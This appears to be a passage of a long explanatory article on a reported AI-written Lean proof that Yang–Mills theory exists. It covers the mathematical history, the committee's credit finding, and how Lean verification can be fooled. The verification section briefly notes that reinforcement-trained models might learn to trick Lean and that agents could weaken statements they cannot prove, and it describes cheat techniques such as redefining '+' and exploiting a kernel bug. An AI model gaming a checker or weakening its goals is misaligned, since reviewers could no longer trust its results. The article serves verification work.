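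Balaban began with a model in two and three dimensions that couples an abelian gauge field to a Higgs field. Around 1985 he published his work on the averaging operation, the least-action field $U_V$, and the decay of the fluctuations around it. nLab's *Tadeusz Bałaban* credits him with establishing ultraviolet stability for lattice Yang–Mills theory in three dimensions and, in papers of 1987 and 1988, stability for small fields in four. The 1987 paper includes the renormalisation of the four-dimensional coupling, which the table above simplifies. Two more papers in 1989 dealt with the large-field regions.

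He proved stability on a torus, with bounds on the total weight that hold uniformly in the spacing. The series did not prove that the averages of Wilson loops or local operators converge, so it produced neither a limiting theory nor a proof of the axioms. It did not construct the continuum theory even in three dimensions, where the interaction becomes negligible much faster at short distances.

Jacques Magnen, Vincent Rivasseau and Roland Sénéor took another route in a 1993 paper on the four-dimensional theory with group SU(2). They worked in the continuum and cut off high frequencies instead of using a grid. Such a cutoff breaks gauge invariance, so they added compensating terms to the action. They then removed the short-distance cutoff and checked that the identities expressing gauge invariance hold in the result. They described this as the basis for a rigorous construction of the Schwinger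 functions. Their work kept a fixed cutoff at large distances and covered only fields without topological twists. A frequency cutoff also loses reflection positivity at intermediate stages, while Wilson's lattice has it automatically.

Progress after that was slow, partly because Balaban's papers are long and very hard to read. Between 2011 and 2014 Jonathan Dimock made the method easier to learn by working through it again for a much simpler theory, a scalar field with a $\varphi^4$ interaction in three dimensions. Ajay Chandra, Ilya Chevyrev, Martin Hairer and Hao Shen approached three-dimensional Yang–Mills theory through a random evolution equation whose equilibrium should be the path integral. They constructed solutions only for short times, but the equilibrium depends on how solutions behave over long times.

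In 2024 Sourav Chatterjee obtained a continuum limit of an SU(2) lattice theory with a Higgs field in every dimension from two upwards, including four. The limit is Gaussian because the coupling goes to zero as a very high power of the lattice spacing, far faster than the logarithmic rate that asymptotic freedom requires. Chatterjee left the construction of an interacting limit as an open problem.

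### What is on record about OpenAI's route

Balaban had bounds in a finite box. According to the passage Woit quotes from the committee's first statement, OpenAI's proof adds the extension to infinite distances and establishes a "proper continuum limit". The passage contains no explanation of how the proof controls the observables or the infinite box, and the tools described above for these tasks are general.

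A remark by Craig, which Woit also reproduces, gives some indirect support for the lattice route. Craig says that OpenAI obtained its unified theory with matter by starting from a particular kind of lattice fermion and taking the continuum limit, and that the Yang–Mills proof supplied the missing piece. That theory is a separate claim and has not yet been assessed.

After the code came out, Woit wrote that OpenAI had produced exactly the sort of compactness proof that the official problem excludes, and had not separately established a mass gap or comparable properties. His claim about compactness is plausible, because a proof that compared successive boxes directly would probably have shown that the infinite-volume limit is unique, and uniqueness is still open. But he does not say whether he means the small-spacing limit or the infinite-volume limit, and a proof could use direct comparison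 for one and compactness for the other.

His conclusion that the existence claim is "extremely misleading" goes too far, though. The official text allows the use of compactness if other techniques establish the properties of the limit, and it does not require uniqueness. Reflection positivity holds in the limit however it is extracted, and the submission passed the committee's stronger tests. The objection is a good reason not to present the result as a solution to exactly half of the prize problem.

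### The finding on credit

In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues report that the submission does not properly credit the earlier work its construction rests on. They call both this and the weak headline theorem "shortcomings". They do not name that work or say whether citations were missing, incomplete or attached to the wrong results.

The committee did not say that Balaban was uncredited, though he is the obvious candidate because it had named his ideas as an ingredient. A proof this long could draw on many people's estimates, and a manuscript might cite Balaban but omit others. There is also no stated basis for listing Magnen, Rivasseau and Sénéor, or any of the later authors, among OpenAI's sources. Their papers are part of the problem's history, but that alone does not show that the model used them.

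Jaffe, a member of the committee, was well placed to notice such gaps. In the 1980s he wrote papers with Balaban and John Imbrie that applied the same averaging method to an abelian gauge field coupled to a Higgs field. Those papers also give him a personal connection to work that may be owed credit.

The fault doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. In an ordinary paper, a citation such as "by Balaban's bound" often replaces part of the argument, and a reader who doubts the step can look it up. A complete Lean proof has to prove the bound again in code, and the kernel accepts the result whether or not a comment mentions where the idea came from. Formalization therefore removes one practical reason for mathematicians to cite each other.

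A physicist who wants to understand the proof needs to know which estimates are new and which are forty years old, with published explanations and known weak points. Without proper references, readers may think the model invented the block averaging, or may overlook the steps that go beyond Balaban's work, even though those steps deserve the closest study.

Priority among living researchers is also a sensitive question. Woit reports that the work in progress Sussman and Alpöge had posted includes a manuscript of about a thousand pages on the three-dimensional theory. They also said that they had an existence proof in four dimensions, including on $\mathbb{R}^4$, but that it consisted of tens of thousands of unchecked pages. OpenAI dates its own prose proof to 9 September 2026. According to 4 gravitons, Alpöge had already been involved in the controversy over OpenAI's proof about fluid flow.

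## How the Lean code was written

Anyone can now download the Yang–Mills code, but OpenAI and the committee have published very little about how a model wrote it. In their statement of 3 November, Douglas and colleagues call the result "LLM produced" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT). They do not say there, or in their statement of 25 November, which model wrote the code, when it did so, how many lines or files the code has, which versions of Lean and Mathlib it uses, or what people did to help.

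### What is on record

OpenAI gave more detail about the other two results in the same announcement. According to DoNews, OpenAI's system produced a prose disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October and a Lean version the next day, then a prose proof about the Kakeya conjecture on 18 October and a Lean version the day after. DoNews gives no date for the Yang–Mills code, but OpenAI's timeline dates the prose proof to 9 September, and the committee was checking Lean code by 3 November. If the prose came first here too, the Lean version took at most eight weeks and may have taken only a day or two.

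OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the September post about fluid flow, describes how the company set groups of AI agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem, including Yang–Mills, from 1 September. OpenAI soon moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, and they finished that proof on 5 September. The Yang–Mills prose is dated four days later. The dates are consistent with both proofs coming from the same effort, but the post does not mention a Yang–Mills result.

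According to the same post, an unreleased internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and a weaker model, GPT‑6 Astra, then turned it into Lean. OpenAI credits the Yang–Mills proof to an internal model, but another model could have written some or all of the Lean code. The reviewers later used Astra to read the code, but this isn't evidence for or against Astra having written it.

Some of the missing facts are easy to find in the code. A Lean project normally records its Lean version in `lean-toolchain` and the exact versions of its libraries in `lake-manifest.json`, and anyone can count the lines. But the finished code does not show how long the model ran, how often it failed, or whether a person chose the definitions. Who chose the definitions matters for judging the theorem, because the committee's review was the first check on them if the model chose them alone, but a second check if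 people at OpenAI had compared them with textbooks before the proof began.

Lausson gives the length of the informal proof as 1,147 pages. The committee compared it with the code, but a Lean proof can reach the same theorem by a different route, so the manuscript is not necessarily a guide to the code. The Lean check does not cover the manuscript, which at that length could easily contain an error even if the Lean theorem is correct. Xena reports that a sign error has already forced the retraction of three of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in early October, and that none of the three came with Lean code.

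### Definitions before theorems

Someone who wants to formalize a theorem about prime numbers can begin with the statement, because Mathlib already contains primes. It has no ready definition of a quantum field theory, so the author has to build one. For a single real field, the first few layers could look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

abbrev Spacetime := EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 4)
abbrev TestFn := SchwartzMap Spacetime ℝ
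abbrev FieldConfig := WeakDual ℝ TestFn

instance : MeasurableSpace FieldConfig := borel FieldConfig

noncomputable def generating
    (μ : MeasureTheory.Measure FieldConfig) (f : TestFn) : ℂ :=
  ∫ φ : FieldConfig, Complex.exp (Complex.I * (φ f : ℂ)) ∂μ
```

The first definition is four-dimensional space with its usual distance. The second is the collection of test functions. A field is then a continuous linear rule that assigns a number to each test function. The `instance` line specifies which sets of fields can have a probability. The last definition is the generating functional $S(f)$ from the Glimm–Jaffe axioms.

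None of this is a theorem yet, but stating the axioms requires some proof. Reflection positivity involves $\theta f$, the test function $f$ reflected in time, so the author must first prove that $\theta f$ is also a test function. Nobody would mention this step on paper, but Lean will not accept the formula $S(f-\theta f)$ without it.

The author also has to make choices that a textbook can leave vague. In terms of $S$, reflection positivity says that

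$$\sum_{i,j}\overline{c_i}\,c_j\,S(f_j-\theta f_i)\ge 0$$

for all test functions $f_i$ at positive times and all complex numbers $c_i$. For the free field, real numbers $c_i$ would be enough. A free field $\varphi$ is as likely to take a given value as its negative, so the imaginary part of $S$, which is the average of $\sin\varphi(f)$, is zero. The operator $\operatorname{tr}F^2$ has no such symmetry, and its $S$ is complex. Restricting the $c_i$ to real numbers then gives a weaker condition. Take the matrix

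$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12 & i\\ -i & \tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

For real $c_1,c_2$ the sum is $\tfrac12(c_1^2+c_2^2)$, which is never negative, but the sum is $-1$ when $c_1=1$ and $c_2=i$. A definition that works for one theory can therefore be too weak for another.

Formalizing Yang–Mills theory takes many more layers of definitions and proofs than formalizing a scalar field. The author has to define the gauge group, the lattice, the link variables, Wilson's action, the averages and the limit, and then prove the basic facts about each.

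### The free field, formalized by four people in nine months

The work of Douglas and colleagues on the free field is the best-documented example of this process in quantum field theory. The four of them, all then at Harvard or MIT, used publicly available AI models. Although the free field has no interactions, the work took nine months, from July 2025 to March 2026. There is no indication that OpenAI used their code.

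They followed Glimm and Jaffe's textbook, which treats a theory as a probability measure on fields, though several other formulations would have been legitimate. Their choices depended heavily on what Lean's libraries already contained and how hard the proofs would be, and they say that some of their constructions are not the ones a physicist would expect. The measure formulation suits Lean because it rests on integration theory, which Mathlib covers thoroughly. The Wightman formulation would have required operators on a Hilbert space from the start.

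The first release assumed three textbook results, the most important of which was Minlos' theorem. The free field starts as a formula for $S(f)$, and Minlos' theorem is used to obtain a measure from it. If $S$ is continuous, equals 1 at $f=0$ and satisfies a positivity condition, then exactly one probability measure on fields has $S$ as its generating functional.

The second assumption, that the space of test functions is *nuclear*, allows Minlos' theorem to apply. A random vector with infinitely many independent coordinates, each with variance 1, shows why some such condition is necessary. Its generating functional would be $e^{-\frac12\|f\|^2}$, which is continuous and positive in the required sense. But the vector's squared length is a sum of infinitely many terms that average 1, so it is infinite and the vector lies outside the intended space. The dual of a nuclear space is large enough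 to contain such vectors. The third assumption, which bears on the analyticity axiom OS0, was Goursat's theorem, that a complex function with a derivative throughout a region is analytic there.

The first release assumed Minlos' theorem, the step that constructs the theory. That was reasonable, because the theorem is decades old and nobody doubts it. The group and volunteers from the Lean community later proved the three assumed results or found ways around them, and the proof of the axioms now needs only Lean and Mathlib. The main advantage of starting from declared assumptions and removing them later is that readers can see exactly what is still missing, as they could in the first release.

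The group used Claude Code, GPT Codex and Gemini as coding assistants. The group recalls that in early 2025 such assistants could not write Lean at the required level. By the middle of the year they were good enough to make the project feasible, and by early 2026 they had noticeably improved again, so some of the group's workflow advice was out of date when it appeared. The group was surprised that long algebraic calculations, which theoretical physicists do every day, were among the hardest things to write in Lean, even though algebra done properly is already rigorous.

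They also guessed that by 2027 a user might hand over an informal statement and let the assistant do everything. That guess was too cautious, since OpenAI's Navier–Stokes formalization, including its verification, took GPT‑6 Astra 17 hours in September 2026.

### A library for the lattice theory

Douglas's other Lean project, *lgt*, written with Fred Rajasekaran, includes a gauge group, which the free field lacks. It contains many of the definitions that a lattice construction of Yang–Mills theory would need. Douglas and Rajasekaran finished its two main theorems on 4 May 2026. Again, no source connects the project with OpenAI's code.

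The library begins with the sites, links and plaquettes of a periodic grid. It then defines the group elements on the links, the product around a plaquette, Wilson's action and the resulting probability measure, and proves that the action is gauge invariant. The definitions allow for different groups, but Douglas and Rajasekaran supply the necessary facts only for U($n$), so anyone who wants to use SU(3) has to add the corresponding facts. The project uses version 4.29.0 of both Lean and Mathlib, along with two of Douglas's own libraries on probability and random fields.

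Its main result is a bound on the correlation between two plaquettes. Write $X_p=\operatorname{Re}\operatorname{tr}U_p$, and let $D$ be the number of grid steps from $p$ to $q$. Then

$$\big|\langle X_pX_q\rangle-\langle X_p\rangle\langle X_q\rangle\big|\;\le\;\frac{32n^2}{1-\alpha}\;\alpha^{\lfloor (D-1)/2\rfloor},$$

where $\alpha<1$ is the bound on total influence in Dobrushin's criterion. The proof follows the influence outwards. A disturbance that has to pass through $k$ links in succession arrives with strength at most $\alpha^k$, and adding up all the longer routes gives

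$$\alpha^k+\alpha^{k+1}+\dots=\frac{\alpha^k}{1-\alpha}.$$

One such step can cover two units of grid distance, so $D$ is divided by 2 in the exponent. With $\alpha=\frac12$ and $D=21$, the last factor is about one in a thousand.

The condition on the coupling is severe. Douglas and Rajasekaran write the action as $\beta\sum_p(n-\operatorname{Re}\operatorname{tr}U_p)$ and need $\beta<1/(32n(d-1))$ in $d$ dimensions. In the normalisation used above for Wilson's action, where $\beta=2N/g^2$, this becomes

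$$\beta<\frac{1}{32(d-1)}=\frac{1}{96}\qquad\text{for } d=4 .$$

For 3×3 matrices, that means $g^2>576$, but the averaging method used for the continuum limit needs $g^2$ well below 1. Another part of the project is meant to extend results about correlations from coarse grids to fine ones, but so far it covers only simpler models of interacting spins. It still relies on several unproved hypotheses.

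### How large these projects are

Before AI, formalization was slow. In their paper on the free field, Douglas and colleagues cite a historical rate of about one week per textbook page. By that measure, one person would need 22 years for 1,147 pages. They also estimate that several hundred volunteers add about 300,000 lines a year to Mathlib. The AI-written projects of 2026 are on another scale:

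| Theorem | Lines of Lean | Years of Mathlib growth at that rate | What the code follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | 2.8 million | 9 | A 2007 monograph |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | About 13 million | 43 | A 1995 exposition |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 144 | 715 papers and books |

These numbers measure the code's size better than its mathematical content. Mathlib's reviewers insist on short, readable, reusable code, which AI agents working in parallel often do not write. For *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*, Zhang, Delaval and colleagues (2026) started with 3.2 million lines and cut 400,000 just by removing code the final theorem did not depend on.

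Three engineers and a group of mathematicians began formalizing background material in May 2026, but the work went slowly and they weren't happy with the code. In September they started over. This time they first divided the proof into about 90 milestones, each with a precise Lean statement and the definitions it needed, and then had AI agents work on many of them at once. The main phase took a little over two weeks and cost about $25,000 in AI subscriptions and rented servers, or about a cent per line, not counting salaries and the months of preparation. GPT‑6 Astra wrote most of the code, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 compared it with the sources and diagnosed blocked work.

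The mathematicians could not read all the millions of lines of code, so they read the milestones. They checked each statement twice, first as written and then in the fully expanded form that Lean produces, where an unintended assumption is easier to see. Once a statement was set, the agents were not allowed to change it, because an agent could otherwise have weakened a statement it couldn't prove. If a statement turned out to be wrong, the agents had to report it, and people corrected it.

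Nobody has published a comparable account for the Yang–Mills code. The length of the manuscript is also a poor guide to the length of the code. By Douglas and colleagues' rule of thumb, a formal proof is about five times as long as an informal one. At 40 lines a page, the manuscript's 1,147 pages would become about 230,000 lines of Lean. The Poincaré project followed a monograph of roughly 500 pages and needed about 5,600 lines of code per page. At that rate, the Yang–Mills manuscript would need more than 6 million lines. Most of the difference comes from foundations that the library lacks and from how wordy the agents are, neither of which can be estimated from a page count.

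The Yang–Mills code also differs from the projects in the table because it had no finished human proof to follow. The Fermat formalization, which an internal Anthropic model wrote on prove2.me, follows a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's original argument. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that Kevin Buzzard, who runs the blog, had been formalizing a more modern proof when Anthropic finished first. Readers can therefore look up steps of the Fermat code in the 1995 account. For Yang–Mills theory, Balaban's papers may help with some of the estimates, but the only account of the whole argument is the manuscript that OpenAI's model wrote.

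Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that formalizing the classification exposed a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems they needed, and that they had to take another route. About a hundred mathematicians had written the original proof over several decades. Translating a new 1,147-page proof probably also exposed problems, and a record of any repairs would help anyone reading the manuscript alongside the code.

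Formalizing quickly also has drawbacks. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large formalization projects but are alarmed by calls to formalize everything as fast as possible. They think that doing this badly would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. Their concern is with the shared library of the future, but it applies to the Yang–Mills code in one respect. People working on the next project, whether they attempt the mass gap or add quarks, will want to reuse the code's definitions of a gauge theory, its lattice version and its continuum limit. If those definitions are awkward or too narrow, they will either build on them anyway or have to start again.

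## What compiling and auditing the code establishes

Anyone can now rerun Lean's check on the Yang–Mills code, but a successful run establishes less than "checked in Lean" suggests. In his 12 November post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about a Lean repository, particularly one that an AI wrote: whether the formal statement matches the announced theorem, whether the code compiles, which axioms the proof uses, and whether a second, independently written kernel accepts the same proof.

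*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the developers' Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are constructed to mislead. It classes any AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This makes sense even if the model has no bad intentions. Rute (2025), in a post on the Lean community's forum, worried that models trained by reinforcement learning (practice with a reward for success) could find a way to trick Lean and learn to use it repeatedly.

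### Reading the statement

Buzzard's example of a bad statement is short. With other names, it reads:

```lean
import Mathlib

def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 3 ≤ k → x ^ k + y ^ k ≠ z ^ k
```

This compiles because it only writes down a statement, without a proof. But the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. The theorem that Anthropic's model proved, as quoted in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026), also assumes that the three numbers raised to a power are positive.

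Someone would soon have noticed Buzzard's mistake, because no proof of a false statement compiles. Trying to prove a statement often reveals that it is too strong, but not that it is too weak, because a weaker statement is easier to prove than the real theorem.

The difference affects how strongly a proof's existence suggests that the statement is right. The formal classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups (the 26 that belong to no family). Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it. That is reasonable for this theorem, because it puts every finite simple group on a list. If the code defined one sporadic group wrongly, the true group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false.

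An existence theorem gets easier to prove when its definitions leave out a required property or state one too loosely. That OpenAI's model could prove its Yang–Mills theorem is therefore no evidence that the definitions are right, so someone has to read them to check. The committee did find the first theorem too weak.

That can be a lot of reading. Buzzard mentions a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, whose statement alone depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

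OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers included Lean code for 290 theorems, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalizations were incomplete. Those papers are separate from the Yang–Mills material, which OpenAI announced later that month.

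People also have to keep reading the code after its first release. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes connecting two large Lean repositories and having to ask whether the statements express the intended mathematics and whether they still do after an update. Guu calls the backlog of unread definitions "semantic debt", because people build further theorems on them while the library still compiles.

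### Compiling the code

The command `lake build` compiles a project and sends its proofs to the kernel. It also runs code that the project's author wrote, because Lean proofs can contain programs that search for the next step. Those programs could delete the user's files, so Buzzard put Anthropic's Fermat code in a sandbox, an area sealed off from the rest of the computer. Compiling the 13 million lines quickly used up the machine's memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the code until he saw it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

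A failed build means there is no checked proof yet, but a successful build isn't enough to establish one. A `sorry` in the project produces only a warning, extra axioms produce no warning, and a hostile file can get around the kernel. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, the pseudonymous Sonny demonstrates this with seven tiny files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. One of the seven skips the kernel's check. It built cleanly, and only replaying the stored proof through the kernel exposed it.

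The blue check marks that Lean displays in an editor beside a finished theorem do not replace a recheck either. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed them beside a nonsense proof a few lines long. The trick used a bug in the function Lean uses to extract pieces of text, not a fault in the kernel, and Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

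### Listing the axioms

The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, prints the axioms behind it. An ordinary proof shows at most the three standard ones:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. This gives the axiom of choice and the rule that every statement is either true or false.
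- `Quot.sound`: when a definition treats certain objects as equivalent, they become equal in the new collection.

The name `sorryAx` means that a proof somewhere is incomplete. In versions up to 4.28.0, `Lean.trustCompiler` means that Lean compiled some calculation into machine code, ran it and accepted the result without the kernel checking the steps. External checkers can't check them either. Any other name stands for an assumption that the author added.

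The axiom list also depends on the version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports what a website's owners found when they applied Buzzard's questions to their own 26 Lean files. A one-line theorem about even numbers uses two axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and three under 4.36.0, with no change to the file. The newer version selects a different library proof of a routine fact, and that proof uses `Classical.choice`. The change is harmless, but a published axiom list should include the Lean version.

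As noted earlier, the list leaves out a theorem's hypotheses, which is a more serious problem. *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, 2026) discloses in its introduction that its partial Lean check of a theorem in geometry takes up to 17 results from the literature as hypotheses.

Michael Douglas, a member of the committee, had used hypotheses in the same way a few months before the review. His paper *Axioms for physical reasoning* (2026) formalized a famous argument about a supersymmetric relative of Yang–Mills theory that nobody can yet prove rigorously. The paper uses Lean's `axiom` keyword only for mathematical assumptions and states the physical assumptions as hypotheses in the theorems, so a reader has to check both the axiom list and the theorem statements. Douglas also thinks the characteristic error of AI-written physics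 is an invented assumption presented as if the model had derived it, so at least one committee member knew to look for that error.

### Comparator

A trick that Rute described gets past all the automatic steps so far. In slightly different code:

```lean
local instance plusMeansTimes : Add Nat where
  add := Nat.mul

theorem looks_false : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first two lines make `+` mean multiplication, so the theorem means that 1 times 0 is 0, which is true. The file builds and passes both a kernel replay and the axiom check, and Lean prints the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. A reader who looked only at the theorem would think Lean had proved something false.

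Comparator, which Lean's developers recommend whenever a proof might be malicious, prevents this by letting the reviewer write the statement. The reviewer puts the theorem in a separate file, called the challenge, and leaves the proof out. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the challenge can be very short, because Mathlib already contains the statement under the name `FermatLastTheorem`:

```lean
import Mathlib

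theorem flt : FermatLastTheorem := by
  sorry
```

Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as data. Outside the sandbox, it replays the proof through the kernel and checks that the theorem matches the challenge. The reviewer also lists the allowed axioms, normally the three above, in a settings file (shown in ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*). In Rute's example, `+` in the challenge would be ordinary addition, so the submitted theorem would not match the challenge.

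For Yang–Mills theory, writing the challenge is most of the work. Mathlib has no lattice gauge theory or Osterwalder–Schrader axioms, so the reviewer must also supply those definitions, either by writing new ones or by reading and copying OpenAI's. The committee's stronger tests are even harder to include. Testing the particular theory that the model built requires the code that builds it, so a large part of the submission would have to move into the file that the reviewer vouches for.

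### When the kernel is wrong

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance and free of `sorry`, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The proof established nothing about the conjecture because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's creator explained the bug a week later in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

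The bug concerned *inductive types*, which are collections that one defines by listing the ways to build their members. The following definitions are harmless, but they have the relevant shape:

```lean
structure Tagged (label : Nat) (α : Type) where
  value : α

inductive Chain where
  | stop : Chain
  | link : Tagged 7 Chain → Chain
```

A `Chain` is either `stop` or a link that contains another `Chain` inside a `Tagged` wrapper. The wrapper has a *phantom* parameter, `label`, which none of its contents mention. To check a nested definition like this, the kernel replaces `Tagged 7 Chain` with a temporary helper type. The helper type doesn't use the label 7, so the kernel dropped it without ever checking that it was a number. An attacker could replace the 7 with an expression that breaks Lean's typing rules and use it to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`.

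Because every statement follows from `False`, the bug could be used to "prove" any theorem, including the existence of Yang–Mills theory. It also got past Comparator, according to the notes for the release that fixed it, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), so a clean axiom list gave no protection. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because an earlier stage checks those parameters and rejects the bad ones. Triggering it required a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

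Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. An hour later, Lean's developers had a fix that makes the kernel check the forgotten parameters. They released the new version the same day.

The fake proof had also passed nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Lawrence Paulson, who created the older proof assistant Isabelle, used this to question the idea of rechecking proofs in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He compares storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that won't start either, and says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that the main kernel had missed.

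The Collatz case is weaker support for this than it looks. Nanoda's bug was different from the kernel's, and its developers had fixed it a week before the report. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs using an out-of-date copy of Nanoda, and the current version would have rejected it. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its treatment of inductive types is translated from the kernel's. So rechecking helps if the second program is up to date and was written independently of the kernel.

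The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists several further soundness fixes, including one for another bug that affected people who relied on Comparator with the official kernel alone. In September, its *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) added fixes for three more soundness bugs that AI testing had found. These discoveries mostly reflect how good models had become at finding bugs that already existed. By December, Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

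The developers responded by shipping four additional kernels with Lean, starting in October. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs them all on a project (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, which Claude wrote under Joachim Breitner's supervision, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of `False` if that set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still break this guarantee. Another of the four, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into Rust, where the same compiler bug is very unlikely to occur.

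Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. But the current method of exporting proofs to outside checkers does not scale to the largest projects, one of which now exceeds 50 million lines.

All the kernels implement the same logic, so they would all be wrong if that logic were inconsistent. Few mathematicians worry about this. Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory remains consistent after adding infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*, which are infinite sizes so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) strengthens this result by showing that Lean and the extended set theory prove the same statements in second-order arithmetic (the language of whole numbers and sets of them). The existence of Yang–Mills theory can probably be encoded in that language.

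### True for the wrong reason

No kernel can help with a theorem that is correct but about nothing. Here is one:

```lean
theorem surprising (n : Nat) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n) :
    1 = 2 := by
  omega
```

No number is both less than 3 and greater than 5, so the theorem never applies, and Lean correctly accepts it. Mathematicians call such a theorem *vacuous*. In a real project, the conflicting hypotheses may be hundreds of files apart and may go unnoticed. The remedy is to ask for an example that satisfies the hypotheses. If a theorem begins "for every compact simple group", there should be a short Lean proof that SU(3) meets the code's definition of one.

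An existence theorem with no hypotheses can still have this fault inside its definitions. Reflection positivity, for instance, is a condition on test functions that vanish at negative times. Suppose someone defined those functions as follows, with `Spacetime` as four-dimensional space and `x 0` as the time:

```lean
def PositiveTime (f : Spacetime → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ContDiff ℝ ⊤ f ∧ ∀ x, x 0 ≤ 0 → f x = 0
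```

The author means "smooth, and zero until time zero". In older versions of Mathlib, `ContDiff ℝ ⊤ f` did mean that $f$ is smooth. In current versions it means that $f$ is analytic, which is much stronger: around each point, a power series determines the function, so an analytic function that vanishes on half of space vanishes everywhere. The only function that satisfies the definition is therefore zero. Put $f_i=0$ in the condition from the previous section, and since $S(0)=1$ it becomes

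$$\sum_{i,j}\overline{c_i}\,c_j\,S(0)=\Big|\sum_i c_i\Big|^2\ge 0 .$$

Every probability measure passes. The axiom that carries the quantum mechanics would still be in the theorem by name, with a complete proof, and would exclude nothing. This is also a case of Guu's second worry, because a Mathlib update alone could turn the right definition into the wrong one. (Nothing on record suggests that OpenAI's code contains this error.)

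Douglas's formalization had to avoid a similar problem. One of its physical hypotheses describes the theory at weak coupling as a series of corrections. Douglas notes that this part of the hypothesis is vacuous unless the hypothesis also fixes how the coefficients scale.

A related fault is a definition that fits the wrong object. Rute's addition sign is one example, and white noise in place of Yang–Mills theory, described earlier, would be another. Three of the seven files in Sonny's demonstrations contain cheats in their definitions or types. These files passed every automatic check, including one by a separate kernel, and only reading them revealed the cheats.

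### An "axiom-free" Yang–Mills proof from 2025

The amateur repository that Washburn advertised in a July 2025 forum post as free of axioms and `sorry` failed at nearly all of these steps. Four days before the post, *Yang-Mills* (2025), a deposit on the research archive Zenodo from the same framework, had already claimed "a fully formalised, axiom-free proof".

Within an hour of the post, Eric Wieser replied that the code did not compile because it referred to things that didn't exist. It still did not compile when Michael Rothgang tried it three days later. At that point there was no Lean proof, even though the code contained no `sorry`.

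Fred Rajasekaran, who later wrote *lgt* with Douglas, singled out the repository's theorem `OS_to_Wightman`. Its name suggests the Osterwalder–Schrader reconstruction theorem, whose proof needs analytic continuation in time, but Rajasekaran saw no trace of that. The theorem states only that some object of type `WightmanTheory` exists, without linking it to the Euclidean theory it is supposed to come from. The proof supplies an object with an empty list of fields.

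The code also gives `trivial` as the proof that the theory respects special relativity and that distant measurements don't disturb each other. In Lean, `trivial` proves the statement `True`. If those lines were to compile, both requirements in the definition of `WightmanTheory` would have to amount to `True`, and every theory would meet them.

The main theorem has a flaw of the same kind, which a reader can see without opening any other file. It states that there are a Hilbert space `H`, a gauge field `Φ` and a number `Δ` with four properties, one of which is `has_mass_gap Δ`. That condition involves `Δ` but not `H` or `Φ`, so it can't mean that this particular theory has a mass gap.

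The code used `native_decide`, a command that runs calculations outside the kernel. Damiano Testa warned that if the final result depended on the axiom behind this command, the dependence would be hard to distinguish from a `sorry`. The thread doesn't establish whether the result depended on that axiom, because Lean can't print the axioms of a theorem that doesn't compile.

### The checks on record for OpenAI's code

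The committee concentrated on Buzzard's first question. The best-documented check on the code, and the one that needed experts, is the comparison of definitions that Douglas and colleagues were making on 3 November, together with the stronger tests that followed.

On the second question, Antipov reports that the reviewers checked whether the code runs. It presumably ran, since the committee treats the formal proof as valid. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues call validity something "which a computer settles", but they do not say who ran the check, on what machine or with which version of Lean.

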